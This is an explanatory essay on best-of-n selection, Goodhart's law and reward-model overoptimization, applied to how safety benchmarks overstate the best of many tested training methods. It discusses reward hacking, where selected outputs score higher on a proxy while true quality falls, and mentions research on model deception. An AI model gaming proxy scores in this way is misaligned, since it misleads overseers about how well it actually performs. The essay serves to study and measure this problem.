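# Best-of-n overoptimization curves as a model of selection on safety metrics

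## Picking the best of many by an imperfect score

Best-of-n selection means producing n candidates, scoring each and keeping the one with the highest score. Employers shortlist applicants this way, and developers of language models use it to pick one answer out of dozens. The score usually stands in for a quality that is harder to measure, so the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests. This gap generally grows with n because a larger pool contains more candidates whose scores are too high.

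The size of that shortfall now matters in practice for AI safety research, because automated programmes can try hundreds of training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. Across all runs the agents wrote up 1,601 methods, which a leaderboard ranked by their scores on safety benchmarks. Suppose the top method appears to remove most of a model's deception. Some of that improvement is a real change in the model, and some is there only because the researchers reported the highest of many scores. Chen and colleagues describe the best of roughly 150 scored methods as "biased upwards".

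### Scores and what they stand for

A proxy score is the measurable score someone uses to select candidates. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball club that drafts players on height alone uses height as its proxy score for playing ability. Tall people do tend to be better at basketball, but the club would choose a clumsy player over a brilliant one two centimetres shorter. For text summaries, a common proxy score is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a machine's summary shares with a person's. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) call ROUGE a rough proxy for quality and set out to find a better one.

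Their replacement was a reward model, which is a model trained on comparisons to predict which response people prefer. Hired labelers read two summaries of the same Reddit post and chose the better one. From tens of thousands of these choices the model learned to give every summary a single number r, fitted so that the difference between two numbers yields the chance that a labeler prefers the first summary to the second:

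$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A lead of one point therefore corresponds to a 73% chance of being the preferred summary. Labelers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of a subset of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. A reward model's scores thus reflect disagreements among the people who labeled its data, as well as its own errors in imitating them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that a high reward-model score is not enough, and recommends held-out human judgments and safety tests on the final system.

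Checking a proxy score requires a second score to compare it with. Experiments treat this second score, called the gold score, as the truth, though it may be imperfect too. Collecting enough human judgments for such experiments is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human labelers and trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models on its choices. The large model produced the gold scores and the others produced the proxy scores. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, used a reward model trained on separate data to score the answers that their main reward model had selected. They expected even this check to overestimate the answers' quality once n became large enough.

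WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a web browser, is also an example of best-of-n. The researchers drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question and kept the one with the highest reward-model score. When n = 1, there is no selection, and the result is an ordinary draw from the base distribution, which is the distribution of candidates before selection. For WebGPT, that is all the answers the model could produce to a question, each with its own probability. For the basketball club, it is everyone who turns up to the trials.

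A safety metric is a benchmark or audit score that researchers use to judge how often a model shows an unwanted behaviour. HarmBench, for instance, tests whether a model complies with harmful requests. In Petri, an automated audit tool, one model talks with the model under test. In the version Chen and colleagues used, a judge then rates the worst behaviour in the transcript from 1 to 10. When someone uses such a metric to pick methods, it is a proxy score like any other. Anthropic, the AI company that published their study, concedes that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

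A safety metric can be wrong about a method because of sampling error or mismatch. Sampling error is the difference between a model's score on a benchmark's limited set of items and its score on endless fresh items of the same kind. A model may happen to do well on those particular items. Mismatch is the difference between what the metric would measure with endless items and the property people want. For example, a model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" would look safe on a crude test and still explain how to make a poison. Adding test items reduces sampling error but not mismatch.

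### Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse

Goodhart's law is the general warning about proxy scores. Writing on monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a well-known example from Hanoi under French rule. The authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so that they could breed and supply more tails.

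The rat catchers changed what they did because of the bounty. Measuring height at the basketball trials doesn't make anyone taller, but the club still ends up with a worse team than its measurements predicted, so selection alone is enough to cause the shortfall. Pure best-of-n is like the basketball trials, because the candidates come from the same base distribution whatever the score is, and the score only determines which of them is kept.

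Selection can mislead even when the score is correct on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if people estimate the value of several options without bias and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to be worth less than estimated. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each is measured with a random error whose standard deviation is one, any single measurement averages zero. The highest of the three averages about 0.85, all of it error. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) compares this with the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has very likely underestimated the costs. It also notes that the choice itself need not be a bad one, even though the estimate of its value is wrong.

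Sampling error on a benchmark produces this curse. It also falls under a broad reading of Goodhart's law, under which Gao and colleagues treat ordinary overfitting as the special case where the proxy is a score on a finite set of samples. Mismatch is more worrying because measuring the winner again on fresh items of the same kind will not reveal it.

### Five candidates, worked by hand

Suppose a language model has written five answers to one question. A reward model gives each answer a proxy score from 0 to 10, and a careful expert gives each a gold score on the same scale. The scores are invented.

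| Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 8 |
| E | 9 | 6 |

Answer E might be long and padded. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of how such errors arise. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

Best-of-1 is a random pick. Both columns average 5, so the proxy score is right on average and there is no gap.

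Best-of-3 draws three of the five answers at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There are ten possible groups of three. Answer E is in six of them and is kept each time. Three others contain D but not E, so D is kept. The last group is A, B and C, and C is kept. The average proxy score of the kept answer is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.0. With the same weights, its average gold score is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5.

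Best-of-5 has only one possible group, and E always wins it, with a proxy score of 9 and a gold score of 6. The same counting fills in the steps between:

| n | Average proxy score of the winner | Average gold score of the winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The proxy score rises at every step. The gold score peaks at n = 3 and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Selection still helped, since the winner at n = 5 beats a random answer by one point on the gold score. But someone who saw only the proxy score would think the gain was four points and would not know that stopping at n = 3 would have done better.

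This can happen even with a good proxy. Over all five answers the correlation between the two scores is 0.82, which most people would consider very good for an automatic metric. Among the top three answers it drops to 0.33, and between the top two the order is reversed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) bases its definitions on this effect. It computes the correlation between measure and goal among only the top fraction α of candidates by the measure, and tracks how it changes as α shrinks towards zero. If the correlation goes to about zero, the paper calls this weak Goodhart, and the measure is useless for choosing among the best candidates. If the correlation turns negative, the paper calls this strong Goodhart, and selecting harder on the measure does harm. A validation study over typical candidates would miss both, because hardly any of its data come from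 the top-scoring candidates, where the selection takes place.

The counting rule works for any number of candidates. Nakano and colleagues sort N samples by proxy score from worst to best and give the sample of rank i the weight

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

which is the share of all groups of n in which that sample comes out on top. The weighted sum of the gold scores is then an unbiased estimate of what best-of-n achieves, and one batch of samples serves for every n up to N. The method is still in use: *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) applies the same weights to 256 samples per prompt. Five samples would be far too few for a real measurement, as the figure for n = 5 rests entirely on the gold score of one answer. Researchers draw many more samples and average over many prompts.

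The base distribution matters as much as the scores. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model can give three answers to a prompt. Two are ordinary, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy scores of 0.62 and 0.48, and each appears 49% of the time. The third has a true quality of 0.4 and appears 2% of the time, but a spurious feature raises its proxy score to 0.64, the highest of the three. On single draws the proxy looks informative because the bad answer is so rare. Under best-of-n, the bad answer wins whenever it is in the pool, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18% for ten draws and 87% for a hundred. The average true quality of the winner rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.81 with ten, then falls to 0.47 with a hundred because the larger pool probably contains the bad answer.

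### Best-of-n as a model of research

A research programme that tries many methods and reports the best one has the same structure as best-of-n sampling. Both make repeated tries, rate them with a single score, and keep the top one. Their parts correspond as follows.

| In experiments on text | In safety research |
|---|---|
| One response to a prompt | One training method, experiment or training run |
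| Reward-model score | Score on a safety benchmark or audit |
| n responses drawn | n methods tried |
| Gold score | How the model behaves once people rely on it |

The left-hand column is much easier to study. A response costs a fraction of a cent, so researchers can draw thousands and repeat the selection as often as they like, whereas a research programme usually runs once. An experiment on text also has a gold score for every candidate, including the ones that lost. In safety research, nobody can look up the bottom right-hand entry at the time of choosing. OpenAI, in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, calls best-of-n perhaps the simplest way to optimize a proxy and notes that its behaviour is easy to analyze. The selection involves no training, and the only setting to vary is n. Researchers express the amount of selection pressure as a KL divergence, which they can calculate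 from n with a formula and which grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n.

If the comparison holds, a team that has tried 150 methods could look up roughly how much to subtract from its winning score. That depends on how fast the gap between proxy and gold score grows with n, and on whether a curve measured on text responses can predict what happens with experiments, methods or training runs. There is reason to doubt the second, because responses to a prompt are independent draws from a single model, while a researcher, human or automated, usually looks at the last result before deciding what to try next. Training methods may also be near copies of each other, in which case 150 tries amount to fewer than 150 independent draws.

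## Counting selection pressure: why it grows as log n

Picking the best of 1,000 candidates is harsher selection than picking the best of 10, but it isn't a hundred times harsher. Researchers measure the harshness as a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the distribution of candidates after selection with the base distribution. A candidate y has some probability p(y) of turning up in a single unselected draw, and some probability q(y) of being the one that selection delivers. The KL divergence is the average, over the delivered candidates, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

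$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. If selection leaves the distribution unchanged, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero.

The KL divergence is easiest to work out for a hard cut-off. Suppose a team keeps drawing until a candidate lands in the top 1% by proxy score. Every candidate in that 1% is now 100 times as likely as before and the rest are impossible, so the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. More generally, accepting only a share w of the base distribution gives a divergence of log(1/w) nats, which OpenAI describes as the negative log probability of the accepted subset. Finding an acceptable candidate takes 1/w draws on average, so the divergence is the logarithm of the average number of draws. Each tenfold reduction in w multiplies 1/w by ten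 and so adds 2.3 nats.

### The formula for best-of-n

Keeping the best of n draws is roughly like accepting only the top 1/n of the distribution, which suggests a KL divergence of about log n. The exact value is a little lower.

Give each candidate a quantile u between 0 and 1, the share of the base distribution that it beats on proxy score. An unselected draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so its density is 1. The winner of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's density, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the base density is 1, this is also the ratio q/p, and the KL divergence is

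$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses integration by parts, which gives −1/n for the remaining integral. The correction (n−1)/n approaches one nat as n grows. It arises because best-of-n is less strict than a cut-off that accepts only the top 1/n. For large n, there is a 37% chance that no draw lies in the top 1/n, and best-of-n then returns a candidate from below the cut-off. Best-of-100 moves the distribution as far as a cut-off that accepts only the top 2.7%.

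| n | KL divergence (nats) | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 |

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. It rises from zero to 2.43 over the first thousand tries and only to 3.58 over the next 999,000. If the roughly 150 methods scored in the study by Chen and colleagues were independent draws, d would be 2.0.

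The formula depends only on n. It doesn't depend on the scale of the proxy score, because selection uses only the ranking, and Stiennon and colleagues count this as an advantage of best-of-n. It doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy either. If someone assigned every possible answer a permanent random number and selected on that, best-of-1,000 would still produce a KL divergence of 5.91 nats and would improve nothing. The KL divergence therefore measures how hard someone has selected, regardless of what the selection achieved.

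### When the formula overstates the pressure

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote in 2020, and for several years other researchers used it as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is not exact in general because the derivation above assumes that no two draws tie, and real candidates can tie.

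Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the score favours one of them. Best-of-n returns the favoured output unless all n draws miss it, so its probability is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 4 the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, because the favoured output can at most double in probability.

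How much this matters depends on how likely the individual outputs are. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 1,000, that error is negligible when every output is much rarer than one in two million, which is easily true of paragraph-length outputs. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) accordingly puts the true divergence for language models almost at the bound. Short factual answers are an exception. When Beirami and colleagues gave Gemma 9B prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around n = 20.

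Ties in the score have the same effect as repeated outputs. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the bound under weaker assumptions that allow different responses to share a score. The bound still holds because merging candidates can only bring the two distributions closer together. This matters for safety benchmarks with pass/fail items. If one method in ten scores perfectly, the winner of a large search is a random pick from that tenth, and the KL divergence stays below log 10, or 2.3 nats, even after a million tries.

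Beirami and colleagues also offer a closer estimate, but it requires the probability of the winning output under the base model. A language model can be used to compute that probability, but nobody knows how likely a research team was to come up with a particular training method, so for research usually only the bound is available. The bound remains in standard use, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) builds a proof on it. A plot that relies on the formula places its points, if anything, too far to the right, so selection achieves its gains with at most the KL shown.

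### One pool of samples for every n

The formula gives a point's horizontal position on an overoptimization curve. The vertical position is the winner's average gold score, which researchers have to measure. Nakano and colleagues point out that running best-of-n repeatedly is wasteful, because each run uses up n answers to produce one number. A pool of 8,192 answers would give only two results for best-of-4,096. Their weighting rule instead treats every possible group of n answers in the pool as a trial. The average over these groups is unbiased even though they overlap, because the answers in each group are independent draws from the base distribution.

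The top-ranked answer always has weight n/N, where N is the size of the pool. This weight was 3/5 for best-of-3 among the five answers worked by hand earlier, and it is 1/2 for best-of-4,096 from a pool of 8,192. The estimate depends on many gold scores when n is a small fraction of N, but on only one or two when n is close to N, so the right-hand end of a curve is its least reliable part. Averaging over prompts makes the estimate more reliable. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias applied the rule to 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026).

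### A ceiling on what selection can gain

The KL divergence also limits how much any selection can achieve. Let g be the gold score, with mean μ in the base distribution, and suppose that its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Formally, for every t,

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{t(g-\mu)}\right] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Now take any other distribution q whose KL divergence from p is K. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so for any function f

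$$\mathbb{E}_q[f] - K = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\left(e^{f}\,\frac{p}{q}\right)\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_q\left[e^{f}\,\frac{p}{q}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{f}\right]$$

Choose f = t(g − μ) with t above zero, and write Δ for the rise in the mean gold score. The two inequalities together give tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t leaves a bound that is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it becomes

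$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

Aouad and colleagues prove the ceiling in essentially this way. The argument doesn't involve a proxy or a number of draws, so the ceiling holds for every method of selection, including one that has direct access to the gold score. Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm can't exceed it.

Best-of-n with a perfect proxy comes close to the ceiling. If gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 4 averages 1.03 against a ceiling of 1.13, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24 against 3.44. If the true effects of 150 training methods vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points, even perfect selection will find a method that is, on average, at most 14 points better than the typical one. A larger claimed improvement would need another explanation, such as sampling error in the winning score.

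Inflation from pure noise has a similar limit. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) considered an analyst who runs m analyses on one dataset and reports the most striking result. They showed that the expected gap between the reported and true values is at most σ√(2I). Here σ is now the noise in a single estimate, and I is the mutual information between the noise and the analyst's choice, which measures how strongly the noise influenced that choice. If the analyst chooses before seeing the data, I = 0 and there is no bias. For the highest of m independent, equally noisy estimates of the same quantity, I equals log m, and the bound becomes nearly exact as m grows.

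Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each benchmark score has a standard error of two points. The bound on the winner's expected inflation is then 6.3 points, and the expected inflation is about 5.3 points if the noise is normally distributed. Reporting the average of the top 15 instead would lower the bound to 4.3 points, because Russo and Zou show that the logarithm then applies to the number of methods divided by the number of results averaged.

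These limits make the square root of the KL divergence, d, a natural horizontal axis. Plotted against d, the ceiling is a straight line with slope σ√2. Plotted against the KL divergence, even ideal selection would give a flattening curve, which a reader could mistake for a flaw in the proxy. Gao and colleagues use d for their fitted gold curves because KL behaves like a squared distance. For example, shifting a whole bell curve to the right by a distance m reaches the ceiling exactly and gives a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²) nats, so doubling the shift quadruples the divergence.

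The straight line depends on the tails of the score distribution. Any score confined to a fixed range, such as a benchmark pass rate, satisfies the condition with σ at most half the range. Reward-model scores are usually unbounded, so they may not satisfy it. Mroueh shows that somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to K, so the ceiling rises faster than d. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the extreme case, in which the proxy's errors are so heavy-tailed that the proxy score can be arbitrarily high even when the KL divergence is small.

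### Why nats do not compare across methods

Two procedures can use the same number of nats and still differ in how hard they select, even when both are simple ways of sampling. The best of 4 beats a random draw on the proxy score 80% of the time and uses 0.64 nats. Drawing until a candidate reaches the top 40% has the same win rate but uses 0.92 nats, even though it needs only 2.5 draws on average instead of 4. Best-of-n also doesn't always achieve the highest average score possible for its KL divergence. In a three-outcome example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), it falls short until n reaches about 50.

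The discrepancy is much larger for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues compared models trained this way with best-of-n at the same average reward. Human labelers rated the summaries similarly, but the trained models were farther from the starting model in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to start to lower it. Best-of-n stays close to the base distribution, and its divergence grows with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts where the last one ended, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps.

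In OpenAI's experience with tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach 10 nats. But "not all nats are equal," as OpenAI put it in its post, and 10 nats from reinforcement learning is not the same amount of optimization as 10 nats from best-of-n.

Part of the reason is that a model can move far from its starting point in KL without its score changing. Suppose training leaves a model opening every answer with a phrase it used to produce once in a thousand answers. That habit alone adds at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1,000 adds, and it may leave both the proxy and gold scores unchanged. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL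 gives clean trends within one method of optimization but shouldn't be used to compare methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the scores and later peaked at a higher gold score.

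## The measured curves and what moves them

Before 2022, researchers had often seen the true quality of the winning sample fall under heavy selection. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect carefully. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, and several later experiments copy their design.

### The founding experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, already trained to imitate human-written answers, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both, and the answer with the higher score always counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, trained each proxy on 90,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.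 The researchers left out two even smaller ones that did barely better than chance.

They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and averaged the winners' gold scores over many prompts. They shifted the scores so that a random answer averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gain of 1 means the winner is, on average, one standard deviation better than a random answer.

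As n grew, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. A formula with two constants fitted the gold curves:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the distance, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α is the initial slope, and β determines how sharply the curve bends downwards. Each proxy has its own α and β. The formula for reinforcement learning has log d in place of the d inside the brackets.

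A formula with two free constants can fit almost any curve with a single bend, so a good fit alone would prove little. The better evidence is that Gao and colleagues settled on the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted their new results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). That is a sixtyfold increase in n, but it extends d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

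The formula describes averages, and single prompts are much more erratic. For one test question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winner at n = 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The proxy score rose each time. A research programme usually selects only once, so its result may be far from the average curve.

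### Where the gold score peaks

The two constants determine the position and height of the peak. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak and not its height. The gain is back to zero at d = α/β, exactly twice as far out. For large n the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so the best number of draws is about

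$$n^* \approx e^{\,1 + (\alpha/2\beta)^2}$$

Take α = 1 and β = 0.2. These values are invented and do not come from any experiment.

| n | Distance d | Gold gain | Share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 72% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 94% |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 | 81% |
| 2 × 10¹¹ | 5.00 | 0 | 0% |

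Most of the available gain comes from the first ten draws. The gold score peaks near n = 1,400, and at a million draws the gain is only about 19% below its peak. Selection becomes no better than a random pick only near 2 × 10¹¹ draws. The curve is flat around its peak, so any n between about 100 and 40,000 gives at least 94% of the peak gain.

The best n is very hard to predict because it grows exponentially with the square of α/2β. If β were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the peak would move from 1,400 draws to about 12, and if β were 0.1, it would move to 2 × 10¹¹. The height of the peak would only halve in the first case and double in the second. An error in the fitted constants can therefore make a forecast of when to stop useless, even if the forecast of how much selection can gain is still roughly right.

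### What moved the curve and what did not

Proxy size had the clearest effect. As the proxies grew, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Because β fell, larger proxies allowed more selection before the gold score began to fall. The trend was regular enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak gold score of proxies of different sizes.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size stayed close to guessing, and selecting with them gained very little. Repeating the same data did not make up for having too little of it. Guessing gives a prediction error of 0.693, which one pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced to 0.686 and four passes reduced to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and gave substantially better gold scores. Larger proxies improved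 faster above the threshold but needed almost as much data to reach it. The researchers warn that this last finding contradicts other results of theirs and may be specific to the set-up. The threshold was measured for comparisons of text answers, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it applies to the number of items in a safety benchmark.

Above the threshold, α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. Gao and colleagues suspected that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons might withstand selection equally well, whether their accuracy comes from size or data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If this were true, a team could judge how much selection a proxy can withstand without running the selection.

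The size of the model that wrote the answers made little difference to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter model with one of 6 billion. The larger model wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. With only two sizes tested, a trend could still appear over a wider range. If the result carried over to research, an agent with better ideas would start from a higher level but still overstate its winner's score by about as much.

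The proxy score was hard to fit. Plotted against d, it looks almost straight but curves slightly, and a straight line fitted poorly. Fits using the same kind of formula as for the gold score were too low at larger KL divergences. This matters less for forecasting, because the winner's proxy score is already known and only the gold score needs estimating.

The gap can be large well before the gold score peaks. Suppose the proxy score rose linearly in d with slope α. The gap would then be βd², which is β times the KL divergence, and at the peak the proxy gain would be exactly twice the gold gain. With the invented constants from the table, the best of 150 draws would have a proxy gain of 2.0 and a gold gain of 1.2, and further selection would still improve the gold score.

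### How the peak grows with data

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues looked for the missing rule for data, using newer and larger models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of real user questions on code, mathematics and many other subjects. The researchers paired the answers to each prompt, giving 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all.

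They trained proxies on different numbers of comparisons M, from 600 to 300,000, and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold score and recorded the gain there.

The peak gain grew very slowly with data. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the results lay almost on a straight line when plotted against √log M, with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). A line against log M fitted nearly as well, at 0.990, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two. Lines against √M and M fitted clearly worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. For the two larger proxies, the tests favoured √log M over log M. With noisy labels, in which chance reversed about a third of the comparisons, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy, at 0.954 against 0.951. In these experiments, the peak therefore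 grew roughly logarithmically with data, but the evidence for the square root is less decisive.

The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that keeps every answer but gives more weight to those with higher proxy scores. Growth is so slow that further gains require far more data. If the √log M line continued, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add only about 30% as much as the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 did.

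Two features of the design could have affected the shape of the line. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to a thousand in the largest, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. The search for the peak also stopped at n = 8,192. If the best-trained proxies would have peaked later, their true peaks are higher than measured, and the real growth is faster than it looks.

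The theory behind the line starts from an idealized case. Every possible response has an independent gold score, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses. It contains no information about the others, so picking one of those is no better on average than picking at random. The best anyone can do is to find the top response among those that are both relevant and in the dataset, of which there are at most about 2pM. The highest of that many draws from a bell curve lies, on average, no more than about σ√(2 log 2pM) above the mean. The ceiling that the KL divergence K places on any selection applies as well, so the lower of the two limits the average gain Δ:

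$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to it. They choose about √(2M) responses in advance and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. They then pick the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. When data is the limit, the gain is smaller than the bound by a factor of about √2 for large datasets. Noisy labels don't change the form of the result, but averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

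This explains why the measured curves rise and why they have a ceiling, but not why they fall. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the bound is flat. The proxy in the proof could not produce a fall either, because it equals the expected gold score given all the comparisons. The responses it selects therefore have the same average proxy and gold scores, so harder selection can never lower the average gold score. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from differences between trained reward models and this ideal proxy.

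The theory also suggests how large a search a proxy can support. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), because beyond that point the data limit the gain and more selection only adds risk. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the largest n a proxy can support should grow at most roughly in proportion to the data behind it. This scaling is inferred from the bound, since the researchers fitted the height of the peak and not the n at which it occurs. If it holds, a search ten times as large needs at least ten times as much data, or a hundred times as much if the data are used to rank a fixed set of responses, as in the researchers' construction. A safety benchmark fits this picture only loosely, because each new method adds its own test results, so the total data grow with the search, but the test items stay the same.

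### More recent curves

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, repeated the design on a smaller scale. Their gold reward model was trained on human preferences. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. With 12,600 answers per prompt, they again found runs in which the gold score rose and then fell.

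They also state a theorem, which is too strong as stated, that for any bounded gold score the best-of-n curve either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. If that were true, a gold score that had started to fall would never recover, and the peak would be easy to find. Suppose, however, that the gold score is 0 for candidates below the 80th percentile of the proxy score, 1 from the 80th to the 99th, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The winner's average gold score then rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.80 at n = 10, falls to 0.10 at n = 1,000, and rises again to almost 1 at n = 100,000. The curve is guaranteed to turn at most once if the average gold score at each proxy rank changes direction no more than once between the lowest rank and the highest. That is plausible for many proxies, but nobody can check it at ranks that the search has not reached.

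In mathematics and programming, an answer is either right or wrong, so the gold score does not have to come from another model. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, and selected among the responses with publicly available reward models. The table shows how often the selected response was correct for one of these reward models, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The right-hand column covers only the problems they classed as showing reward hacking, their term for accuracy that falls as n grows.

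| n | All problems | Problems with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32.6% | 15.8% |
| 256 | 35.1% | 16.3% |
| 1,024 | 36.1% | 15.1% |
| 4,096 | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| 8,192 | 37.3% | 3.7% |

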